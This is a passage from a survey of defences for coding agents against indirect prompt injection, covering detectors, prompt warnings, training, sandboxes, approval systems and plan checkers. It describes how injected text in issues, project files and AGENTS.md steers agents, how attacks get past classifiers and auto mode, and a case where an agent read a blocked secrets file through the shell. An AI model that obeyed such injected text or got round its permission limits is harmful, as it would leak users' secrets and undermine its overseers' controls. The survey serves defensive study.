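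Raising the threshold did not solve this. With F1 kept at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-alarm rate on these prompts averaged 23%. In one run examined in detail, the detector was confidently wrong on about a third of the full set of difficult harmless prompts, scoring them 0.9 or higher. Training on additional tricky but harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples the researchers had written themselves, but left many on the prompts from public collections.

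PIDS-Bench uses standalone English prompts rather than an agent's tool results, and Shire and Kim chose the difficult ones to provoke errors, so the 31% doesn't estimate how often the detector would be wrong in normal use. But many software projects routinely deal with security and system prompts.

### Why software projects are hard to screen

A project can contain text that looks like an injection for legitimate reasons. Developers often write instructions to each other and, increasingly, to AI agents. They also report vulnerabilities, quote attacks and write tests for injection detectors.

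Keyword matching handles this badly. In the GitHub census, 116 of 123 matches were false alarms. A phrase list would also miss attacks that use other words or other languages. Shire and Kim's simple keyword detector had both problems, finding 3.5% of the injections in their main test and flagging 23% of the difficult harmless prompts.

Language models with more context also struggled. Nakibly and Babo used a fast model to pick out suspicious hidden text and a stronger one to check each candidate alongside the item's title and the repository's name. After they removed text copied from project templates, 1,019 items were still labeled "attack". Manual review confirmed 32, or 3%. Another 101 were projects coordinating their own agents, often in commanding language. The models had given the other 11 of the 43 confirmed attacks a different label.

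As with the keyword search, the false-positive rate was very low. The 987 incorrect labels came from 4.9 million items with hidden text, or about one item in 5,000. Some of the distinctions depended on facts outside the text. For example, the reviewers did not count injections that owners had planted in their own repositories to test their agents, and the wording alone may not distinguish these from a stranger's attack.

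Formatting also causes errors. Liu gave the detectors about 2,500 excerpts from GitHub READMEs, and PIGuard flagged 24.6% of them. The flagged excerpts were full of tables, badges and links rather than instructions. Removing the markup reduced the rate to 5.6%. Liu left two other detectors out of the comparison because they flagged every harmless README excerpt.

There is less evidence about how many attacks detectors miss in code, and it is mixed. One of Shire and Kim's detectors caught at least 99% of the injections phrased for medicine, law and finance but only 43.5% of those phrased for programming. A much simpler word-counting model caught 91.6% of the programming ones. In BIPIA's code-repair questions, Liu's Qwen judge caught 61% of one group of attacks and 69% of another. Sheltron, which was excellent on τ-bench, caught 16% of the first group.

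In *CodeSentinel*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a detector specifically for source code. It splits a program into its grammatical parts, scores each part, and removes or neutralises the suspicious ones in the copy the model receives. Its F1 score averaged 0.80 across six families of attack, compared with 0.70 for the best of three earlier code detectors. It reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.1-Codex-mini from 18.3% to 5.8%.

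The approach can do damage that an email filter would not, because the program or the programmer may need the suspicious part. On one set of short programming problems, cleaning harmless code lowered the share of correct solutions by 6.2 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues also say their system does not fully handle long-running agents or attacks spread over many files.

### How many alarms would be false

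A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but a coding agent may read dozens of files and command results in one task. Suppose that a task involves 50 harmless outputs, that the detector flags each with a probability of 1%, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

so about 39% of such tasks would be interrupted. To bring that down to 5%, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

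Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. A detector that misreads one project's log format may flag it repeatedly, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer tasks. There are signs of this in Liu's data. AgentDojo tasks had 3.5 outputs on average, so PIGuard's rate of 29.5% would have blocked about 70% of tasks if its errors were independent and every task had the average length. It blocked 59.8%.

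The second calculation concerns the maintainers who have to investigate the alarms. Imagine screening all 142,716,078 items in Nakibly and Babo's census, 43 of them attacks, with a detector that catches 82% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless items. It would catch about 35 attacks and raise about 1.43 million false alarms:

$$\frac{0.01 \times (142{,}716{,}078 - 43)}{0.82 \times 43} \approx 40{,}000$$

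That is roughly 40,000 false alarms for each attack detected. The calculation assumes that the detector would perform as well on GitHub as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo at that threshold, which none of these studies tested. It also counts only the 43 confirmed attacks, although the true number is higher.

If one item in 1,000 were an attack at a heavily targeted project, the same detector would raise about 12 false alarms for each true one, which a security team might accept. Screening only the 4.9 million items with hidden text would reduce the overall ratio to about 1,400 false alarms for each true one, but it would miss every attack written in visible text.

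### A detector as one filter among several

All these tests used fixed attacks, and results are likely to be worse against an adaptive attacker. Fomin notes that Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

A weak detector can still be worth having if it rarely interferes with harmless tasks. It requires no change to the model, and many of the real attacks on GitHub were crude enough that a filter might stop them. In Wang and colleagues' test with GPT-4.1 mini, Meta's Prompt Guard reduced the attack success rate only from 30.8% to 21.8%, but the agent completed as many harmless tasks as before.

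Meta uses its Prompt Guard 2 classifier as one part of a larger system, alongside a model that audits the agent's reasoning and a scanner for insecure code. Anthropic also pairs its detector with a separate check on the actions that the agent proposes. An injection then succeeds only if the detector misses it, the agent follows it, and the second check allows the resulting action.

The failure rates of a detector and an agent can be multiplied only if the injections that the detector misses are no more persuasive than the rest. In that case, if the detector misses 20% of injections and the agent without a detector follows 10%, only 2% should succeed with both in place. In Wang and colleagues' test, the missed injections were more persuasive. Prompt Guard completely stopped two of the six kinds of attack, but the two kinds that worked best on the undefended agent still succeeded more than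 half the time.

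## Can a model be made to ignore instructions in the content it reads?

An injection that gets past a detector has an effect only if the agent follows it. Developers can make that less likely by adding text to the prompt that warns the model or marks which parts of the context came from outside. The company that makes the model can also train it to give outside text less authority. Both approaches help, sometimes a great deal, but neither is guaranteed to work. Coding agents are harder to protect in these ways because a repository also contains instructions that the agent is supposed to follow.

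### Warnings and markings in the prompt

Prompt-level defences can be used with any model, including one that a developer can reach only through an API. A well-known example is spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024. The harness marks or encodes retrieved content so that the model can recognise which text came from outside.

Nguyen and colleagues tested three defences of this kind on five small or inexpensive models. They reused the subset from their guard-model tests, which had 20 attacks and up to ten especially vulnerable tasks.

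- **Explicit warnings:** The harness puts the user's task in brackets and tells the model to follow only the bracketed text. It repeats a short reminder after every file or command result.
- **Delimiters:** The harness wraps each result in markers that name the kind of source, such as file content, and adds a reminder not to treat instructions inside them as commands.
- **Paraphrasing:** The agent's own model rewrites each result in neutral language before the agent reads it, leaving code, file paths and numbers unchanged.

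| Defence | Average attack success rate | Change, in percentage points | Reported changes in completed tasks, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | | |
| Explicit warnings | 14.3% | −43.9 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite +42.4, GPT-4o-mini +8.6, Gemma 3 12B −16.9 |
| Delimiters | 25.7% | −32.5 | GPT-4o-mini −3.6, Gemma 3 12B −18.3 |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9% | −16.3 | |

Explicit warnings did far better than the guard models, which left the attack success rate at about 44%. Delimiters reduced successful attacks on all five models. Paraphrasing made two models more vulnerable, raising the rate by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5 14B. A model may still treat a neutral restatement of an instruction as a step to carry out.

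The comparison is imperfect because the defended and undefended runs didn't always cover the same tasks. Four of the five models were tested with these defences on only seven of the ten tasks, and only one of the four, Qwen3 4B, had an undefended baseline on the same seven. Those seven included the benchmark's four most vulnerable tasks, so for the other three models the mismatch probably doesn't make the defences look more effective than they are. The result for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is more doubtful because it had only 70 undefended runs, yet it accounts for both the largest fall in attack success (68.6 points) and the large rise in completed tasks.

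The attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody rewrote them to get around the warnings. In other tests, similar instructions did not stop Tenet's attacks through false crash reports, and security rules did not clearly reduce successful attacks in Zhu and colleagues' study of malicious code.

In August 2026, *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues) tested a system prompt containing guidance about specific known attacks rather than one general rule about where instructions may come from. The system writes this guidance in advance from past attacks and recorded failures, and keeps it in the context for the whole session. Across six models, the share of harmful execution tasks that succeeded fell from 67.4% to 43.6% when one document covered every class of attack, to 36.2% when each document covered a group of related classes, and to 14.5% when each covered a single class. The documents all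 had the same maximum length, so covering more classes left less room for detail about each. The operator of a general-purpose coding agent doesn't know which attack is coming, so the agent needs the broadest version, which reduced successful attacks the least.

These figures are weak evidence about injection, because Wu and colleagues gave the agents harmful tasks directly, and their benchmark does not separate instructions in project files from instructions in the request. Their test for side effects was also limited. Agents refused on safety grounds in only 0.14% of cases across 731 ordinary programming tasks, but the researchers did not check whether the agents could still complete those tasks.

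### What training changes

Researchers have tried to train models to treat retrieved content differently from instructions. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources in a model's context. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should use tool results as information without following instructions in them. StruQ trains a model on inputs in which special markers separate the instruction from the data. SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer a good answer over a bad one to the same input. Meta SecAlign applies this to Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

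An invented example, based on the failing date test from earlier, shows how preference optimisation could work for a coding agent.

1. The trusted part of the input is the user's request to fix the test. The data part is a project note that gives the correct time zone. The trainers have added a sentence to the note that asks for a weaker security check.
2. The preferred answer is an edit that sets the test's time zone to UTC and changes nothing else.
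3. The rejected answer is an edit that weakens the security check.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Let $x$ be the input, $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected answer. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and $\pi_0$ the probability that the original model gives it. A common version of the method minimises

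$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the model's changes count. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22, taking $\beta$ as 1.

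The preferred answer in this example uses the note's information about the time zone. If that answer ignored the note altogether, the model might learn to ignore retrieved content, which would make it bad at programming.

Nguyen and colleagues compared Meta SecAlign with the ordinary Llama models it builds on, testing each on the same 400 combinations of attack and task.

| Model size | Attack success rate, ordinary Llama | Attack success rate, Meta SecAlign |
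|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 25.8% | 11.5% |
| 70 billion parameters | 29.6% | 7.8% |

The larger model ended up safer even though it started out slightly more vulnerable. But about one attack in thirteen still succeeded, and these attacks were also fixed in advance.

Training a model to ignore instructions in the content it reads is also expensive, and its effects are hard to interpret, according to Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*. Developers who rent a closed model usually can't retrain it this way, so they depend on the training its maker has done.

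### What the companies report

Companies publish some of their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Digital Applied (2026) summarises the card that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. In coding tests with adaptive attackers and 200 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

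If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeed, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of at least one success, compared with over 98% for Opus 4.8. Successes may cluster in a few weak scenarios, so the chance in a typical scenario could be much lower. The figure shows what training has achieved only if it describes the model without extra safeguards, such as the detector in Claude Code.

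Anthropic describes the model's vulnerability to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, which is a more modest assessment than the fivefold improvement suggests. The company has also tested its defences through a live bug bounty that covered several kinds of agent.

OpenAI's latest figures for GPT-5.6 are higher but cover more than coding. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on the Sol version, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. These are averages over OpenAI's test environments, where attacks could come through an email, a web page, an uploaded file, a code repository or a tool response. Sol failed on only about 0.05% of the direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models. Tests of direct attacks, in which the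 attacker is the user, can therefore make a model look much safer than it is when it reads a stranger's text.

Luna had the lowest rate of the three in OpenAI's tests, but it was the only model to carry out any of the real GitHub attacks in Nakibly and Babo's replay. The two tests used different attacks and harnesses, so they don't contradict each other, but Luna's low average in OpenAI's own tests did not predict good performance on text people actually posted.

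In tests outside Google, Isbarov and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash followed half of the attacks it faced in live GitHub workflows.

Several of these models already have successors. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September card, resistance to indirect injection had improved again. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September.

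### Why labels do not settle who is speaking

Harnesses already use role tags to label text in a model's context as system, user or tool text, or as the model's own reasoning or reply. If models relied on these tags, they would give an instruction injected into a tool result no authority, however it was worded. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models rely more on how text sounds than on its tag.

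To test this, they trained probes like Fomin's, but to recognise roles instead of attacks. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in each of the five role tags in turn. Because the words stayed the same, a probe could learn only the effect of the tags. Given new text, the probe estimates which role the model has internally assigned to it.

The researchers first tried this on a short conversation about gardening, where the wrong label made almost no difference. The probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's words.

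A similar pattern appeared in 200 real conversations and four models when user-written messages were relabelled as tool output, which is roughly the situation in an indirect injection. The probes still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user, and never more than a 20% probability of coming from a tool.

This matters for security only if it affects what agents do, so Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file while it summarised a web page. The harmful request was always the same, but the text around it varied. The success rate rose from 2% among the attempts where the probe rated the request least like a user's words to 70% among those where it rated the request most like them. The researchers could measure this resemblance before the model produced any words.

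That experiment shows a strong association but doesn't fully establish the cause, because changing the surrounding text might also make a request more persuasive in other ways. The association persisted, though, when the researchers controlled for the role the surrounding text claimed. They have better causal evidence for a different attack, in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. When they reworded that text to remove the resemblance but kept the argument, attack success fell from 61% to 10%. But most of that evidence comes from harmful requests in a chat, where the attacker is the user.

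Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might resist an injection. It might detect that the text came from a tool, which should protect it however the text is worded, or it might have learned to recognise common attacks, which offers little protection against unfamiliar ones. They conclude that current models mostly rely on recognising common attacks. This would explain how a model can do well on a fixed benchmark and then fail against attackers who keep changing their approach. However, the conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurements, which cover four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, probably all smaller than the leading commercial systems.

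The same findings suggest why delimiters help only partly. A delimiter gives the model one more sign of where text came from, but the text's style can suggest a different source. A detector could perhaps flag text whose label differs from the role measured inside the model. The researchers leave this as an open question.

### What a proof can rule out

Experiments can show that today's models confuse data with instructions, but not that every future model will. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) attempt a more general argument in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They argue that no training or filtering inside an ordinary language model can guarantee that the model's security decisions, such as whether to call a tool, depend only on the meaning of untrusted text and never on its encoding or phrasing.

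The argument has three steps. The first concerns whether the model can recover where text came from. A model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the same token gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for telling them apart is

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 when the distributions don't overlap. With a TV of 0.9, for example, even a perfect classifier would be wrong 5% of the time.

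The second step concerns attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different parts of its context. At each position it computes a weighted sum

$$h = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_j v_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_j v_j$$

in which $T$ is the set of trusted tokens, $U$ the set of untrusted ones, $v_j$ the information from token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its weight. The model uses the total to choose its next action, so untrusted text contributes to that choice unless all its weights are zero. A model with zero weights there could not use the text at all.

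In the third step, Pant and colleagues note that there are infinitely many ways to write the same request, while training covers only a finite number. Good behaviour on the training examples therefore doesn't logically guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

The conclusion is narrower than the paper's phrase "perfect prompt-injection prevention is impossible" might suggest. The third step shows that finite training can't certify a model as safe, not that some attack must succeed. The first step is certain for individual tokens. Deeper in the network, though, the numbers also reflect position and surrounding text, and there the paper assumes that trusted and untrusted text overlap. Its supporting measurements come from one older model and show only that the difference between the two kinds of text varies from layer to layer.

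The property in the proof also differs somewhat from resistance to injection, because it allows decisions to depend on what untrusted text means. An agent that obeyed every stranger's instruction, however it was phrased, would satisfy the property and be completely insecure.

The proof also doesn't show how often attacks succeed, and a system without a guarantee can still resist most of them. In a small accompanying experiment, two older models refused to carry out any of five injections, although the injected text changed the length and tone of their replies.

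The argument doesn't apply to systems that enforce the separation by design, for instance by processing trusted and untrusted text separately or by letting a program outside the model authorise each tool call. Pant and colleagues cite *ASIDE (2025)* as an early step in this direction. In that design, a token that belongs to an instruction keeps its normal embedding $E$, while the same token in data becomes

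$$E' = R\,E$$

where $R$ is a fixed rotation. An attacker who controls only the words can't forge this mark, because the software applies it according to where the text came from. Every token also carries it, whereas a delimiter appears only at the edges of a passage. But training still has to teach the model what the rotation means, and rotated text still takes part in attention. The mark is therefore more secure than a written label without guaranteeing that the model acts on it.

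### When the agent should follow the repository

*ASIDE* assumes that the system's designer can decide in advance which text is data. Its example is an email program, where the content of a message should always count as data. That rule is much harder to apply to a software project.

A user may ask an agent to build an unfamiliar project without knowing the necessary steps, which are in the project's build instructions. If the agent treats those instructions only as information to report, it can't do the job. The same applies to AGENTS.md and to projects' hidden notes to their own agents. The explicit warning in Nguyen and colleagues' test tells the model to ignore any instruction in a file. Taken literally, that would forbid the agent from following any of these. Their benchmark doesn't show how much of the drop in Gemma's completed tasks came from that rule.

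Kang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a user who asks an assistant to complete every item on a to-do list in an email. They argue that the only secure solution is for the user to mark that text as trusted. Their system, IntentGuard, has the model list the instructions it will follow, then traces each one to its source. If an instruction came from untrusted text, the system either asks the user to confirm it or removes the text and runs the model again. On a benchmark of web tasks, IntentGuard cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 100% to 8.5% on one model and from 72.6% to 10.9% on another.

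A coding agent could use the same method, but the confirmations might become a burden. Building one project can involve a dozen documented steps, and a user who doesn't know the project would struggle to judge them. Marking whole files as trusted would reduce the number of confirmations, but a file's name doesn't prove who wrote it, as NVIDIA's demonstration with AGENTS.md showed.

Training could teach a model to ignore some instructions in retrieved content rather than all of them. The training examples would need to include some where the preferred answer follows a repository instruction and some where it doesn't. The earlier sentence about the setup script could appear in both kinds of example, with a different author each time. To learn the difference, the model would need reliable information in its input about who wrote each instruction. Style would be a poor guide, because maintainers,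 users and attackers all write instructions in much the same way.

Another possible rule is to follow repository instructions only when they help with the user's task. This would stop an agent asked to fix a test from also weakening a security check. It would not stop Hall and Engelbrecht's attack, in which the harmful setup step appeared to be part of getting the project to work. It would also help little with a model like GPT-5, which often wrongly treated injected instructions as required steps.

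## Can limits on the agent's permissions contain an injection that succeeds?

Some injections will get past a detector, and the model will follow them. The damage then depends on what the agent can do, which the harness and the operating system control. Least privilege, an old principle in computer security, means giving an agent only the access its task requires. These limits don't depend on recognising hostile text, so an attacker can't get around them just by rewording the injection. They prevent theft well but do much less to prevent harmful changes to files the agent is supposed to edit.

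### Three capabilities that add up to a leak

Suppose a public project runs an agent that reads and sorts new issues, including those posted by strangers. It has a token for the organisation's private repositories because the maintainers want it to match public bug reports with internal ones. It can also post comments to ask reporters for missing details. A stranger could file an issue with instructions for the agent to look up something private and post it in a comment.

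An agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally can leak the data to whoever wrote the content. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. A single tool may supply all three, as GitHub's MCP server did in Invariant Labs' demonstration. Removing any one of them prevents the leak, but the project loses something different in each case.

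| Capability removed | What this prevents | What the project loses | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading strangers' text | Strangers can't steer the agent through issues | Sorting of public bug reports, which was the agent's job | Arrive through text from a maintainer or supplier |
| Private repositories and other secrets | The agent has nothing private to leak | Matching public reports with internal ones | Post misleading comments or apply wrong labels |
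| Comments and every other way to send data out | The agent can't pass on what it reads | Tailored questions to reporters | Apply wrong labels |

This project could probably do without the comments. The agent would choose one label from a fixed list, and an ordinary program would post a standard question on any issue labelled as incomplete. A choice among eight labels carries at most three bits of information ($\log_2 8 = 3$), so very little could leak that way. Willison argues in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that sending data out is generally the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making a system much less useful.

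Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a design rule. In one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as human approval. Changing state includes editing a file or merging a change, so the rule covers more than leaks.

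An agent can follow Meta's rule and still be useful to an attacker. More than half of the real attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census sought free work or a false verdict rather than secrets. An agent that sorts issues can let a bad one through even if it has no access to anything sensitive. Meta's rule allows this because it is meant to prevent only the most serious consequences.

Meta's own coding example is an internal agent that can run code on a company's production systems but is not allowed to read untrusted text. The harness filters everything in the agent's context by author, and people review text that the filter wrongly excludes. This could work in a company where every author is an employee, but it would be harder to apply to an open-source project, which exists partly to take contributions from strangers.

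Meta also lets an agent's permissions change during a session. For example, a coding agent could research a library online and then lose its internet connection before it opens private code. This prevents a leak, but any injected text from the research stage stays in the context and could affect the code the agent writes.

### Deciding what reaches the agent

Before the model receives an issue, the harness can delete whatever GitHub doesn't display, so maintainers and the agent read the same text. Nakibly and Babo showed in their replay that this stops attacks in hidden text. Visible instructions still reach the model, and a project that relies on hidden notes to its own agents would have to keep them where only its own automation can write.

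A project can also let only maintainers start the agent. This keeps a stranger from triggering one attempt after another, and the maintainer may notice a suspicious issue before running the agent on it. But the agent still reads the stranger's text once a maintainer runs it on that issue, so the harness has to check who wrote each comment as well as who started the run. New issues also have to wait for a maintainer, which removes much of the benefit of sorting them automatically.

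Instruction files such as AGENTS.md need stricter treatment, because agents are supposed to obey them. A harness can refuse to load any version that a maintainer hasn't approved, and require new approval whenever the content changes. Approving the file once by name would not be enough, because a file with that name can be malicious. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a malicious library wrote a new AGENTS.md while the agent was building the project.

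Codex has partial protection against this. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it may start in read-only mode until the user trusts a folder. Codex also keeps the Git and agent configuration folders read-only, even in a project the agent can edit. AGENTS.md is normally outside those folders, so this restriction does not cover it. Edits to settings files need approval too, because a project's Claude Code settings can expand where sandboxed commands can write.

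### Credentials that are worth less to a thief

A stolen credential does less damage if it expires soon and gives access to little. GitHub Actions creates a temporary token for each job, and a project can limit what the token permits. The sorting agent's token might allow it only to label issues.

Codex's cloud version keeps some secrets away from the agent. OpenAI makes them available while a setup script installs the project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts, so an injection can't make the agent leak them. Without them, the agent can't run a test that needs to log in to a real database unless the developers provide a substitute. For credentials that an agent has to see, Willison recommends using non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

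OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential gives access to a system but doesn't establish which actions the user has authorised. This is the confused deputy problem again. For example, an agent whose token only allows it to label issues can still be tricked into mislabelling them for an attacker.

### What a sandbox blocks and what it leaves open

A sandbox restricts a program and everything that the program starts. For a coding agent, the operating system usually limits which files a command can change, and the sandbox also controls which internet addresses the command can reach. Anthropic argues that an agent needs both kinds of limit, because a hijacked agent with no network limits could send out private keys, and one with no file limits could alter the system to regain network access.

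The table shows how the two leading products worked in mid-2026, according to their makers' documentation.

| | Claude Code's command sandbox | Codex on a developer's machine |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The user turns it on | On by default |
| Changing files | Only in the project folder, unless the user allows more | In the project folder and temporary folders, except protected ones |
| Reading files | The whole computer, except places the user blocks | Users can block chosen files, such as local secrets |
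| Network | Approved domains only, with a question to the user about new ones | Off, with a request for approval when a command needs it |

Enforcing permissions outside the model matters because an agent may look for another way to do the task when one tool fails. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. A rule stopped the agent's file-reading tool from opening a file of secrets, so the agent read the file through the shell.

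Network limits help less when the agent needs a site that the attacker can also read. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's can let data leak, and the sandbox does not inspect the contents of encrypted connections. The issue-sorting agent needs GitHub to do its job. If it can post comments there, it can still leak private data even when the rest of the internet is blocked, so the project also has to restrict the token's permissions.

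Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but Anthropic notes that built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points) run directly on the developer's machine. A connected tool might therefore send data out even if the shell has no network access. Running the whole agent in a container or on a separate machine would restrict these tools as well.

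If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, by default Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, although an administrator can make it stop instead. OpenAI warns that if a user turns off Codex's sandbox inside a container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the credentials for Codex. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows network access to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

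Researchers have also found flaws in the limits themselves. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, could leak files through an address on its approved list. In July, Willison reports, Ayush Paul found a gap in the rule that limits which web pages Claude's chat assistant can open, and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by removing the assistant's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched. Both products are for general use, but coding agents rely on the same kind of restriction.

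A sandbox can work as designed and still allow a harmful edit. The agent needs permission to change the project's code, so an injected command that weakens one of the project's security checks stays within the limits.

### Asking someone to approve the action

When an action falls outside the limits, the harness can request the user's approval. A developer who gets dozens of these requests a day may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

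Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. They refused about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

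The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. But Anthropic's data from real use also suggests that how carefully users review a request depends on what they are asked to approve. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may pay more attention to a single question about a plan than to many questions about its steps.

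In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. A classifier reviews each tool call and tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study. The testers would have caught only 6 of the commands it missed, and 110 got past both.

Those commands tested judgement about danger in general. To test injections, Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. But even without extra safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and some of the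 tasks involved a web browser instead of code.

The difference was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. According to Codex's documentation, automatic review keeps the normal sandbox while full access removes it, so the sandbox may account for part of this improvement.

A second test arranged by Anthropic was harder for auto mode. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave it more information about the repository and the rules for handling data, it missed 7%. Anthropic had used some of those attacks to decide what to change, but the updated classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set that Anthropic had never seen.

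In late August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, auto mode prevented the agent from stopping the harmful code. This is compatible with the earlier result from Trajectory Labs, which used a fixed set of attacks, but it shows that zero successes there did not mean auto mode was secure.

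Automatic review also leaves most edits alone. OpenAI's reviewer considers only actions that already need approval, and a change inside the project folder usually doesn't need it. Anthropic's classifier checks every tool call, but it mainly targets damage that is hard to undo or reaches outside the user's environment. An injected edit that weakens a security check in the source code may cause neither kind of damage.

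### Comparing an action with the user's task

Another way to judge an action is to check whether the user's request calls for it. Auto mode does some of this checking, and three research systems from 2026 are built around it.

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, use a separate planner that receives only the user's request and the list of tools. Because it never reads retrieved content, an injection can't influence its list of expected tool calls. The harness compares each call that the agent proposes with this list:

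- It runs a call that matches exactly.
- It blocks a call to any tool that isn't on the list.
- If the tool is on the list but the details differ, it asks another model whether the difference is harmless.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on the 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, with the agent told to obey commands in tool results. The attack success rate was 72.8% without PlanGuard and 0% with it. The fixed rules alone stopped every attack, but they also blocked 27% of harmless actions in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the model that judges differences reduced the overall false-positive rate to 1.49%.

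This perfect score depends on the benchmark's design. InjecAgent has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attacks, so an attack usually needs a tool that the planner had no reason to list. But a coding agent uses one shell to run tests, install packages and send data. Once the planner lists the shell, the fixed rules can't distinguish a harmful command from a useful one, so the second model has to decide. That model's input also includes the agent's explanation of its actions, which an injection may already have influenced.

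*CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks commands, file paths and network destinations as well as tool names. The system drafts rules from the user's stated goal and asks the user to confirm them before any tool runs. At each tool call, the harness blocks what the rules forbid, permits what they allow and asks the user about anything else. It also removes recognisable secrets from the text the agent sends to tools and receives from them.

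Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models. On three benchmarks of injected web and local content, at least 92.8% of attacks failed without ClawGuard, and every attack failed with it. Attacks through tool descriptions and skills (reusable packages of instructions and scripts for agents) were harder to stop. With ClawGuard, the share of attacks that failed rose from 56.7% to 86.7% for skills. On two benchmarks of MCP attacks, it rose from 62.1% to 89.5% and from 75.9% to 94.2%.

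The rules are easiest to write when the user knows in advance what the agent will need. The issue-sorting agent needs to read issues and apply labels, and a maintainer could confirm that in a minute. Someone who asks for a fix to an unfamiliar bug can't know which files and commands the fix will require. The agent then has to ask the user about everything the rules don't cover, which brings back approval fatigue.

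Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, avoid planning the whole task. Their system works one step ahead:

1. When the agent chooses an action, it also predicts one to three tools that it might plausibly use next.
2. If its next action uses a different tool, ActGuard looks for the passage in earlier tool results that caused the change. It also traces details such as addresses and commands to the text they came from.
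3. A verifier model reads the user's request, the action and the suspicious passages, and decides whether any passage is an injection.
4. ActGuard hides the passages that the verifier identifies and has the agent choose again. It then checks the new action in the same way.

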